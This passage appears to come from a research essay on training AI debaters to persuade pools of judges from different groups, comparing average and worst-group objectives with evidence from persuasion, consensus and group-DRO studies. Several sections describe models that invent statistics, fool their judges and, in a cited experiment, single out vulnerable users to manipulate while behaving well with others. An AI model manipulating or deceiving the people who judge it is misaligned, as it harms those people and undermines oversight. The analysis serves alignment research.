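On social media, disinformation sometimes fell while the audience's approval rose. With the biographical audience, disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 14.7% after rejection fine-tuning and by 28.9% after text feedback. With the demographic audience, it fell by 25.1% and 3.4%, respectively. Qwen's disinformation more than doubled under both methods with the biographical audience. With the demographic audience, it fell by 11.9% after rejection fine-tuning but rose by 77.4% after text feedback. Competing for approval can therefore increase disinformation, but it doesn't reliably do so.

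El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. It is unknown whether the campaign speeches would persuade real voters.

The experiment also doesn't compare the expected-win and worst-group objectives. El and Zou trained on the majority's choice, so a speech that won 11 votes to 9 counted as much as one that won 20 to 0. This is closer to the majority-panel objective than to the expected-win objective, and they had no worst-group version. The biographical voters included film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and neither audience consisted of political groups. Finally, the voters compared two separate speeches, so no opponent could point out an invented figure.

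### What survives when every group can object

When groups are tied for the lowest win rate, a new premise improves the worst-group objective only if it raises the win rate in all of them. Training is therefore likely to remove premises that at least one group rejects and leave those that every group accepts.

There are two exceptions. If the debater's win rate is much lower with one group than with the others, the worst-group objective rewards a premise that pleases this group even if it lowers the win rates with the others, until the rates are equal. A speech can also give different groups different reasons for the same answer. For instance, it might defend a forest on religious grounds and then on economic ones. This works if judges ignore reasons they don't share, but not if hearing those reasons puts them off.

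The pressure to satisfy every group might favor shared reasons and evidence, since a debater that can't rely on partisan loyalty would have to find facts that both sides recognize and show why they support its answer. But it might instead favor speeches that nobody can object to. For example, a debater assigned to defend a higher tax on the rich might say that everyone should pay a fair share, praise both parties' good intentions, and never mention a tax rate.

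Which reading is right depends on the arguments available. In an invented example, a speech with a partisan premise wins 62% of debates in the large group and 46% in the small one, while a vague speech wins 52% in both. The partisan speech is better under the expected-win objective, with an average of 58.8%, and the vague speech is better under the worst-group objective. But if a speech based on shared evidence wins 58% in both groups, it beats the vague speech under either objective. Worst-group training favors vagueness only if no substantive argument has a higher win rate in its weakest group than the vague argument has in its own.

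A debater also has less room to be vague than someone writing a joint statement, because it must defend an assigned answer against an opponent. The opponent can ask what the tax rate would be, but if it was trained on the same objective, it may avoid proposing a rate of its own.

The table separates what El and Zou measured from what the worst-group objective might do to the same kinds of rhetoric.

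| Kind of rhetoric | Measured when training on the majority's choice | Inferred for worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| Populist slogans | Rose in all eight election runs | Remain if every group likes them |
| Attacks on one political side | Appeared in a published example, but not counted separately | Decline if that side has its own judge group |
| Invented figures | Rose in seven of eight election runs and three of eight social media runs | Remain if no group notices or minds |
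| Vagueness and praise for every side | Not measured | Increase if no substantial argument works in every group |

El and Zou suggest that populist language became more common with both audiences because it appeals broadly across demographic groups. If so, it may not be divisive, and the worst-group objective would reward it too. But one trained model's speech attacked "the radical progressive left," and a debater would have a reason to drop that attack if the judge pool included a progressive group.

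A false statistic that every group believes raises every group's win rate, so both the expected-win and worst-group objectives reward it.

### Evidence from consensus statements

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of combining people's approval when a language model writes a statement for a group to agree on. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote short opinions on political questions. A 70-billion-parameter model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, and the system chose the one with the highest average predicted agreement.

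Choosing by the average is similar to the expected-win objective, with each person treated as a separate group. In another experiment, Bakker and colleagues also chose candidates by the product of the predicted scores and by the lowest predicted score. Choosing by the lowest score is similar to the worst-group objective.

The choice of rule made no reliable difference in the expected direction. Statements chosen for the highest average score did better with the person who agreed least than statements chosen for the highest minimum score, which had been expected to do best. This was the only comparison in which the confidence interval excluded chance. Bakker and colleagues think that choosing by the average may already raise approval among dissenters, which would explain why all three rules had similar results.

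The reward model could be another cause. It learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so its scores may not be comparable between people, as in MaxMin-RLHF. If they aren't, the person with the lowest score may not be the one who agrees least. Choosing among 16 candidates also optimizes much less strongly than thousands of training steps. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the two objectives would produce similar debaters.

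An experiment by Bakker and colleagues provides some evidence against the pessimistic reading that the model's statements were generic enough to please everybody. The researchers sometimes left a participant's opinion out of the model's input without telling anyone. Those participants agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, although they rated the writing similarly for quality. If the statements had been generic, both groups should have agreed with them about equally.

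In one published example, a clear position also did better than a compromise. Four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and only one of them wanted a general ban. The statement chosen by average approval opposed the ban outright. A version of the model without the selection step proposed a ban only where children are present. The supporter of the ban disagreed "somewhat" with the first statement and more firmly with the second, and the other three also preferred the first. A single example can't establish a pattern, but it shows that everyone in a group can prefer a clear position to a compromise.

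None of this rules out vagueness tailored to a particular group, such as a statement that is specific about everything except the point in dispute. Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred their statements.

### How minority views fared in mediation

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed the method into the Habermas Machine and tested it with more than 5,000 people. Participants wrote opinions, ranked several AI-written statements, criticized the top-ranked one and then ranked revised versions. The system chose its candidate statements through a simulated election that gave every participant's predicted ranking equal weight, so it didn't use a worst-group objective.

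Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. They used a text-analysis model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the policy in question. They calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement. On average, minorities made up 29% of their groups, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. That weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. Participants preferred the revised statements 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the cohort.

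Letting people object can therefore increase a minority's influence even when the selection rule treats everyone equally. But the participants' own views moved more often toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Outside raters also thought the AI's statements captured the majority view better than human mediators' statements did, and saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds included the minority view.

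The raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, which counts against the idea that they succeeded by saying little. The statements also seem to have changed minds, since agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average but didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

The increase in minority weight is harder to interpret. A statement that makes a real concession to the minority would move toward the middle of the scale, but one that avoids taking a position probably would too. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without sharing its view. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) criticizes the study on these grounds, arguing that the rankings can't show whether participants integrated their perspectives or merely found the statement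 acceptable enough. Debate verdicts are limited in the same way, since winning in every group doesn't show why the judges were persuaded.

Without a process for hearing objections, language models may favor the majority from the start. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented the opinions of self-described minorities less well than other opinions. If a debater's starting model has a similar bias, worst-group self-play might not correct it.

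### Persuading an uncertain audience

Economists have studied worst-case persuasion in a more abstract setting. In models of Bayesian persuasion, a sender decides in advance what to reveal in each possible situation. The receiver knows this rule, updates correctly on the message and then acts. The sender can withhold information but can't lie, so these models cover selective disclosure but not invented statistics or flattery.

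Sapiro-Gheiler (2023), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences*, considers a politician who wants voters to approve a welfare program. Each voter has a cutoff and approves only if the program's expected benefit is above it. The politician knows the average cutoff but not how the cutoffs are distributed, and maximizes approval under the worst distribution with that average.

In the simplest version, the program either works or doesn't. Suppose voters initially think it has a one in three chance of working, and their average cutoff is 0.40. If the politician knew that every voter's cutoff was exactly 0.40, she could design messages that raise their belief just above 0.40 about 83% of the time and lower it to zero otherwise. But if 2.4% of voters had a cutoff of zero and the rest had one of 0.41, the average would still be 0.40, and only about 2% would approve.

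The best worst-case plan spreads the voters' beliefs out. One time in six, the message reveals that the program doesn't work. Otherwise, the resulting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.80. A voter with a cutoff of r, up to 0.80, then approves with probability

(5/6) · (1 − r/0.80)

Since this is a straight line, average approval depends only on the average cutoff when all cutoffs are below 0.80. The politician gets 42% approval, and voters with cutoffs above 0.80 can't lower it further. Saying nothing would be much worse, because beliefs would stay at one third, and if every voter's cutoff were 0.40, nobody would approve.

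Sapiro-Gheiler contrasts this with earlier results for a sender who knows the distribution of cutoffs. For many common distributions, that sender reveals bad outcomes precisely but combines the best outcomes into a single message. A sender who prepares for the worst distribution avoids combining outcomes this way, because doing so leaves too many beliefs at a single value. When good outcomes are likely enough to begin with, revealing everything is an optimal worst-case plan.

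This supports the optimistic reading, but only for voters who all value the program's benefits and differ in how much benefit they require, so that good news makes all of them more favorable.

*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) uses the example of a job candidate to show that caution can also lead a worst-case sender to reveal less. The candidate has a 50% chance of being qualified and chooses which referees the recruiter will hear from. A long-term contract is worth 1 to the candidate and a short-term contract 0.1. The recruiter is almost indifferent between offering a qualified candidate either contract, and the candidate doesn't know which the recruiter slightly prefers.

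If the recruiter prefers the long-term contract, full disclosure is worth 0.5 to the candidate, because half the time the recruiter learns that the candidate is qualified and offers that contract. If the recruiter prefers the short-term contract, full disclosure is worth only 0.05. The worst-case sender plans for the second recruiter by mixing some unqualified cases with the qualified ones. Two thirds of the time, the recruiter is then 75% confident that the candidate is qualified, which is just enough for a short-term offer. This is worth about 0.067 with either recruiter. Compared with full disclosure, the candidate gains less than 0.02 with the second recruiter and loses more than 0.4 with the first. A worst-group debater could similarly choose a weak, vague claim over a precise one to gain a little in its worst group.

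Gradwohl and colleagues also prove that such examples are rare. In almost all models with finitely many situations and actions, a sender who is very slightly uncertain about the receiver's preferences can do nearly as well as one who knows them. This suggests that preparing for the worst case barely hurts performance when judges differ only slightly, but the theorem doesn't cover groups with opposed values.

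Opposed values can make silence the best plan for a sender. Suppose everyone thinks a bill has a 50% chance of increasing immigration. One group supports the bill if it thinks the chance is at least 40%, and another if it thinks the chance is at most 60%. A sender wins both groups by revealing nothing but always loses one by revealing the truth. Silence is therefore best under both the expected-win and the worst-group objectives.

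In a debate, an opponent can reveal what the other debater withholds. If half of all such bills would increase immigration, an opponent who always revealed the truth would win each group half the time, instead of never. That would raise its average and its lowest group win rate equally, so either objective would reward it for revealing the truth.

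## Judges the debater can recognize or fool

So far the debater has had to make the same speech to every judge, and pleasing one group could mean losing another. A debater that can tell which group its judge comes from avoids this conflict. Against the common-ground opponent in the running example, it can use the majority appeal with the large group and the minority appeal with the small one, winning 60% of its debates in each. No single approach used with both groups has as high an average win rate or as high a worst-group win rate.

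Let m_g be the highest win rate that any approach can reach in group g against a given opponent. A debater that can choose a separate approach for each group can reach m_g in every group. This maximizes both its average win rate, at Σ_g p_g · m_g, and its lowest win rate, at min_g m_g, so the expected-win and worst-group objectives share an optimum.

The worst-group objective can also have other optima. Suppose the best possible win rates are 75% in the large group and 60% in the small one. A debater that wins 60% of its debates in both groups still achieves the best possible lowest win rate, although its average win rate is 12 percentage points below the best possible average. A trainer could prevent this by using the average to break ties.

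In self-play, training can waste effort on the small group. If a debater already argues as well as possible before the large group, better speeches to the small group would raise its average win rate against its copy but not its lowest, because its win rate with the large group would stay at 0.50. Training would still reward the improvement because the group weights don't change in self-play.

### When recognition is imperfect

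Suppose the debater gets a cue about the judge's group, and the cue is right equally often for both groups. The table shows the win rates of the best debater under each objective, again against a common-ground opponent.

| Accuracy of the cue | Expected-win debater: large group, small group | Worst-group debater: large group, small group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50 |
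| 80% | 0.58, 0.46 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60 |

When the cue is 80% accurate, half of the judges it places in the small group belong to the large one, because the large group has so many more members. The expected-win debater therefore argues from common ground when the cue indicates the small group, and switches to the minority appeal only if the cue is more than about 89% accurate. The worst-group debater ignores group sizes and starts tailoring its speeches when the cue reaches 67% accuracy. Above 89%, both debaters behave identically.

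The KL penalty can separate the two objectives again. If the penalty is an average over randomly drawn judges, the expected-win debater faces the same trade-off in every group between winning more and drifting from the starting model. Under the worst-group objective, with final weights q_g, the penalty on speeches to group g is effectively β · p_g/q_g. If the small group has 20% of the judges and a weight of one half, its effective penalty is 0.4β, while the large group's is 1.6β, so the debater departs further from its starting model to win over the small group. A similar choice would arise if the model had too little capacity to learn two good sets of arguments.

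### Private and public persuasion

*Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) studies a sender who knows a relevant fact and wants voters to elect a particular candidate. The sender can give each voter a private message or make one public announcement. Sending everyone the same private message amounts to a public announcement, so private messages always do at least as well as public ones.

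In their example, the candidate's position is equally likely to be A, B or C, and each of three voters favors a different position. Voting for the candidate is worth 1 to a voter if the candidate holds their favorite position and −1 otherwise, while voting for the rival is worth −1/4. A voter therefore supports the candidate if the chance that the candidate holds their favorite position is at least 37.5%. Without any information that chance is 33%, so everyone votes for the rival. But if the sender publicly rules out one of the two positions the candidate doesn't hold, the remaining two each have a 50% chance, and the candidate wins two of the three votes.

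In the same example, private messages improve both the expected-win and worst-group objectives. Under the public plan, each voter supports the candidate two thirds of the time. No public plan can win more votes on average, because three positions can't all have a 37.5% chance at once. A private plan can send each voter a favorable message whenever the position is their favorite, and five times in six when it isn't. Each voter then supports the candidate 89% of the time, which raises both the average and the lowest rate from 67%. A sender who needs only a majority gains nothing from private messages here, since the public announcement already wins every election.

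Castiglioni and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can find the best plan for winning an election with private messages. For public announcements, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best result unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This result concerns the hardest cases, so a debater could still learn good public speeches in ordinary ones. The model also has only one sender, whereas a debater's opponent can tailor its speeches too.

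A trainer who wants to prevent tailoring could put judges from different groups on the same panel and have them read the same transcript. El and Zou's models also addressed a shared audience, writing each speech for all 20 voters.

### Do debaters adapt to the judge?

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models choose a position to suit the judge. The researchers first measured the opinions of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on 300 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. Each model answered every question five times and then answered a paraphrase of it. The researchers discarded any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 questions.

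They then asked each model to choose a side to defend and told it that its goal was to convince the judge. In one condition, the model also read a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its opinion. For example, a model that had put professional duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice.

The four models rarely abandoned their earlier position without a description of the judge, and did so more often when they had one. The difference was significant both in debate and in consultancy, where a single adviser faces no opponent (p < 0.0001 by McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no outcomes). The two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, and the other two in consultancy.

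The experiment doesn't show that switching wins debates, because Claude 3.5 Haiku judged them all and was told to be objective instead of playing the described character. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own measured opinion, so switching to please the described judge may have lost them votes with the real one. The judge also had strong leanings. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, it picked the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, across different debaters and orders of presentation.

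Carro and colleagues used prompted models and gave them the judge's description directly. Rahman and colleagues also did no training when they compared debaters that knew the judge's persona with debaters that didn't. In the training setup described earlier, debaters can't choose a side, so they would have to tailor their arguments to the judge instead.

Debaters might also have to work out who is judging. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a system to ask for charitable donations. After each exchange, one model estimated the listener's personality as a list of 81 numbers, and another used the estimate to choose among 27 persuasive strategies. Versions with the estimate generally earned more reward than versions without it.

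However, language models played the listeners, and the rewards came from predictors that explained only 1% to 16% of the variation in outcomes. The result shows how a debater could recognize a judge during a conversation and use that, but it is weak evidence that doing so would persuade real people. A judge who asks questions gives the debater more to infer from than one who only reads the transcript.

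### Singling out judges who are easy to fool

A debater that recognizes its judges can also learn which ones it can manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users who described personal problems. Most users rewarded appropriate advice, but some approved when the model encouraged harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and manipulate them, while behaving well with the rest.

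The model was small and no real users took part, but two years later, Kenton and colleagues' generator still learned to exploit its judge when it had no critic.

Suppose a manipulative speech raises a debater's win rate from 0.50 to 0.95 in a group that makes up 2% of judges. This adds 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009 to the average win rate. If the debater must give every judge the same speech, the manipulation raises the average only if it lowers the win rate among the other 98% by less than about 0.9 percentage points. If the debater can give the speech only to the vulnerable group, the win rate among the other judges doesn't change, and the expected-win objective rewards the manipulation however small the group is.

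The same manipulation raises the lowest win rate only if the vulnerable group is the worst one. If every group starts at 0.50, fooling one leaves the minimum at 0.50. But if the vulnerable group starts at 0.40 and the others at 0.50, the manipulation raises the minimum by 0.10 and the average by 0.011. The worst-group objective then rewards it about nine times as much as the expected-win objective does.

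This protection also depends on how the trainer defines the groups. If the vulnerable judges are spread evenly through a pool grouped by politics, they make up 2% of every group. Fooling them raises every group's win rate by 0.009, so the minimum rises as much as the average. Even when the vulnerable judges form a separate group, the worst-group objective only removes the reward for fooling them and doesn't penalize a suspiciously high win rate.

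Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are usually harder to target than users, because the model knows nothing about the person who will rate its output. It can then learn only tricks that work on average across annotators. Annotators who talk to the model directly are an exception. For debate, this suggests hiding the judge's identity and limiting contact before the verdict. These precautions would also prevent harmless tailoring, such as explaining a point in terms the judge already uses.

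### Taking the lowest score as a safeguard

The case for worst-case scoring is stronger when the judges are imperfect measures of the same thing. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preference data, changing only the random seed. They then compared scoring a language model's answers with one reward model, with the mean of all five scores, and with the lowest of the five. A much larger reward model supplied the "true" score that the small ones were meant to predict.

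Using the lowest of the five models' scores protects against an exploit as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, whereas a single large error can raise the mean. In some runs, the researchers also mislabeled 25% of the preference data to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

One test generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. With mislabeled data, choosing by the mean score across an ensemble of reward models eventually made the true score fall, while choosing by the minimum did not. Using an ensemble instead of a single reward model raised the final true score by up to about 75% with mislabeled data, compared with about 30% with clean labels.

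In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum across reward models reduced this overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, which held back improvement.

But Coste and colleagues took the minimum for each answer, whereas the worst-group objective averages each judge's scores before taking the minimum. The difference matters when judges make different errors. Suppose a debater knows one trick that fools judge X and another that fools judge Y, and uses each in half of its debates. If a trick raises the chance of winning the fooled judge's vote from 0.50 to 1, the debater averages 0.75 with each judge, and the worst-group objective counts this as an improvement. If both judges scored every speech and the trainer used the lower score, the tricks would gain nothing,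 because the judge who wasn't fooled would always set the reward. A trainer who mainly wants protection against errors should therefore take the minimum for each speech.

### When the judges share errors

Neither kind of minimum helps if the same trick fools every judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often this could happen, using nine models from seven families as judges. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label.

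If k judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. However many judges the trainer added at the same correlation, the total would never exceed about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. On a task closer to debate, in which the judges chose the better of two responses, the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

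These effective-vote figures measure how much information a vote or an average contains, and they don't translate directly to a minimum. With a minimum, it is enough for one judge to notice the error, and at least one judge was right on about 95% of Kohli's items. But training could push the debater toward the other 5%, because arguments that persuade every judge earn the highest reward.

The minimum can also reject good answers. All nine judges were right on only 290 of the 1,000 items. If a debater had defended the most common human label on each item and needed every judge's approval, at least one judge would have rejected it on the other 710. Many of the items were deliberately ambiguous and no debate took place, so these figures don't predict the error rates of a debate panel. They do show that the minimum can become too strict as judges are added, long before it becomes safe.

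Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the analysis to 32 models. By the same measure of errors, the larger panel was worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Because the individually most accurate judges tended to make the same mistakes, replacing at most two of them with less accurate ones made panels of five or seven both more accurate and more varied.

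### Disagreement due to error and disagreement due to values

Li and colleagues also question whether a judge that disagrees with the majority is always wrong. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a judge that chooses the second label still agrees with a sizable minority. They therefore compared the panel's answers with the full distribution of human answers. By this measure, the 32 judges represented human opinion about as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. On a separate set of online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, where values plausibly matter more, a different panel of 32 was only about as accurate as 1.5 people.

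When judges are trying to measure the same thing and disagree because some have made mistakes, using the lowest score is a form of caution. The trainer can check the judges against known answers, give them more information, or drop one that is consistently unreliable. The five reward models in the ensemble experiment disagreed this way, since they learned from the same data and there was one true score to predict.

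When judges disagree because of their values, there may be no true score for the lowest win rate to approximate. Using the lowest win rate is then a fairness rule that gives priority to the group the debater persuades least often. Dropping the lowest-scoring group would defeat its purpose. Members of a group are also supposed to decide alike, so correlated verdicts within a group are not in themselves a defect.

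Real pools mix both kinds of disagreement. Rahman and colleagues' skeptical judges, for instance, were harder to persuade partly because they rejected more wrong answers. A trainer could use questions with known answers to help estimate how reliable each group is on facts, but a group that makes factual mistakes can still have values that deserve weight.

The two kinds are especially easy to confuse in simulated pools. If one language model simulates every group, the groups can express different values while sharing that model's blind spots, so a trick that fools the model would work in every group. A trainer could instead have several models simulate each group, take the lowest score among those models for each speech, average these scores within each group, and then take the lowest group average. The first minimum would guard against errors by individual models, and the second would apply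 the fairness rule between groups.

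## Why worst-group training is unstable, and what softer objectives change

Using the worst-group objective as a fairness rule assumes that better arguments could win over the group with the lowest win rate. But the group weights depend only on win rates, which can be low for other reasons. The judges may vote at random, or no debater may be able to persuade them. The trainer may have too few verdicts to estimate the win rate reliably, or the debater may have learned the habits of a few judges and so fail with new ones. The experiments on these problems come from classification and preference training, so their results apply to debate only if the same mechanism operates there.

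### Judges who vote at random

Judges who flip coins or always vote for the same answer give every debater a win rate of 0.50 and hardly influence training under the expected-win objective. Under the worst-group objective, however, a group of these judges becomes the debater's worst group once its win rate with every other group exceeds 0.50, and no argument can raise its win rate with them.

For example, if the debater wins 58% of its debates with other judges and the step size is 1, each update raises the coin-flippers' relative weight by about 8%. A group that starts with 10% of the weight has 90% after 55 updates. The other judges then supply only a tenth of the training signal, while the KL penalty pulls the debater back toward the starting model at full strength.

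If the fixed opponent is the starting model, the best solution is not to train. The starting model already wins half its debates in every group, no debater can raise the lowest group win rate above 0.50, and any change adds a KL penalty.

Partial noise has a milder effect. If a random 20% of a group's verdicts are reversed, a true win rate of 70% looks like 62%, and the group can appear worse than one where the debater really wins 65% of the time.

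In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) tested this kind of noise on a simple classifier. They used three groups with 450, 450 and 100 training examples, and flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. The classifier was too simple to memorize the wrong labels, so its loss on the noisy group stayed the highest, and group DRO trained on that group alone. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method. Its learned solution also varied much more across six runs, with a variance of 1.88 compared with 0.32.

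Even so, 80% of the noisy group's labels were right and followed the same rule as the other groups' labels, so the classifier still learned something useful from them. A debater would learn nothing from coin-flipping judges, so the damage to debate training could be worse.

Instead of favoring the group with the highest loss, Piratla and colleagues favor the group whose training step would most reduce the average loss over all groups. If g_i is the gradient for group i, the basic version multiplies that group's weight by

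exp(η · g_i · Σ_j g_j)

Coin-flippers have an average gradient of zero, so they gain no weight on average. (The implemented version also rescales each gradient to a length that depends on the group's loss, which could enlarge a gradient that is pure noise.)

This remedy would change the objective in debate. Piratla and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a stationary point of the average loss across groups, which may not be good for the worst group. When a small group's values conflict with everyone else's, a step that helps that group can hurt the average, so the algorithm would reduce that group's weight too.

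In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied robust training without group labels, which concentrates on the examples with the highest loss. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the robust models' accuracy jumped up and down and was lower than with ordinary training, although their training loss fell smoothly. Robust training became stable after the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made it unstable again but barely affected ordinary training.

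Their remedy discards a small fraction of the examples with the highest loss and trains on the worst of the rest. The trainer has to choose a fraction at least as large as the true share of outliers, which is usually unknown.

A debate trainer could discard the judges with whom the debater does worst, but would need many verdicts from each judge to rank them. Some of the discarded judges might also be the dissenters that the worst-group objective is supposed to protect. Showing judges the same debate twice, without letting them remember their first verdict, would help distinguish dissenters from judges who effectively flip a coin. The coin-flippers would contradict their first verdict half the time, while committed dissenters rarely would.

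*TPO* (2026) protects preference training against wrong preference labels within each group, changes in each group's prompts, and changes in the mixture of groups. Standard direct preference optimization keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses, while TPO has a finite optimal gap. This limits how strongly the model fits a mistaken label, but a noisy group could still have the highest loss and receive most of the weight.

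### Groups that no debater can win

A fixed opponent may be so good at appealing to one group of judges that the debater loses with them whatever it says. That group then keeps most of the weight, so a tiny gain with its judges counts for more than a large loss with other groups. The table adds such a group to the running example, with invented win rates.

| Debater's approach | Large group | Small group | Hostile group | Lowest win rate | Largest regret |
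|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority appeal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Minority appeal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Common ground | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The worst-group objective now favors the minority appeal, which gains one point over common ground in the hostile group but loses 20 in the large one.

Regret is how far an approach's win rate in a group falls below the best that any approach achieves there. That best rate is 0.60 in the large and small groups and 0.22 in the hostile one. A trainer who minimizes the largest regret chooses the common-ground approach. Regret also solves the problem of judges who flip coins, because every debater wins equally often with them and so has zero regret.

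An alternative that takes less compute is to score each group by the debater's improvement over the starting model. This helps when a group starts with a low win rate but responds to better arguments. It does not help with a group that no debater can win, because that group's improvement stays at zero, which becomes the lowest score once the debater improves in every other group. If the starting model is also the opponent, the baseline is 0.50 in every group, so subtracting it does not change which group scores lowest.

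Minimizing worst-case regret has done better than maximizing worst-case value in preference training. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true rewards for the possible responses to a prompt differ from the learned ones by at most a fixed total. Standard robust training maximizes the lowest expected reward possible within this limit, while their method minimizes the largest regret possible within it.

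An example with two responses shows why the standard method is more pessimistic. Suppose their learned rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, and the true rewards may differ from these by a total of 0.5. Under the standard method, the worst case subtracts 0.5 from the reward of whichever response the model gives more often, so the best policy is to give each response half the time, regardless of which scored higher. The regret method gives the higher-scoring response 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards put the responses in the right order, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the standard robust policy's.

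Experiments with the regret method used a language model with half a billion parameters and a separate reward model to measure improvement over the starting model. The best version of the method reached a peak improvement of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 0.79 for standard robust training. A version that used a hard maximum instead of a smoothed one reached only 1.17, so regret alone did not guarantee an advantage over GRPO.

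This experiment involved uncertainty about a single reward, and the learned reward model agreed with the separate one on 85.7% of pairs. Judge groups with opposed values, by contrast, have no common ranking that a regret method could exploit. The result supports using regret when some groups are harder to win than others, but it doesn't show how much a debater would gain.

In debate, minimizing regret can also reward manipulation, a problem this experiment did not test. A manipulative debater can win nearly every time with a group of easily fooled judges, so the best possible win rate for that group is high. If that rate is 0.95, an honest debater that wins half its debates with those judges has a regret of 0.45, and training will concentrate on closing the gap. To avoid this, the trainer would have to calculate the best possible win rate using only debaters that pass some check for honesty.

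### A minimum that is too low by chance

If the debater's true win rate is exactly 0.50 in each of eight groups, and the trainer estimates each rate from 25 verdicts, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the lowest of the eight averages about 0.36. One group then appears to be about 14 points behind, although all the groups are equal, and a different group will probably be lowest in the next batch. With 100 verdicts per group, the lowest estimate still averages only 0.43.

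These errors accumulate because each update multiplies the previous weights. With 25 verdicts per group, a step size of 1 and nothing to correct the drift, one of two identical groups would typically have about four times the other's weight after 100 rounds. If the groups respond to arguments, training more on one of them should raise its win rate and reduce its weight again, but this correction doesn't happen for groups that don't respond.

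A running average reduces the noise in the estimates. If each new batch counts for 10% of the average, the standard deviation falls from 0.10 to about 0.023, and the lowest of the eight estimates averages 0.47. But the data behind each estimate is about nine rounds old on average, so training responds more slowly when a different group becomes the worst.

Averaging doesn't help much if the trainer feeds the results into the same multiplicative update, because the errors still add up to almost the same total. The trainer also has to make the updates smaller or calculate the weights afresh from the current average. Reducing the step size from 1 to 0.1 would cut the typical ratio between the weights of two identical groups from about 4 to 1.15, but shifting weight toward a group that really is behind would take ten times as long.

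In the small MATH test by Panaganti and colleagues, an ordinary group DRO method concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while their own method, which uses running averages, kept about 24 active. They attribute the ordinary method's concentration to noisy estimates. But the methods also differed in how they grouped problems and corrected for group size, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

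A trainer who uses the same verdicts to pick the worst group and to report its win rate introduces a similar bias, which usually makes the debater look worse than it is. Using half the verdicts to pick the group and the other half to measure its win rate removes this bias.

### Learning the judges instead of the arguments

Giving a small group a large weight can also lead to overfitting. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with large neural networks on two image tasks and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, contradictory sentence pairs often contain words like "never," so a classifier can use those words as a shortcut. The groups separated examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails, and the smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

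The table shows accuracy in the worst group on test data. "Full" training continued until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly.

| Task | Ordinary, full | Group DRO, full | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
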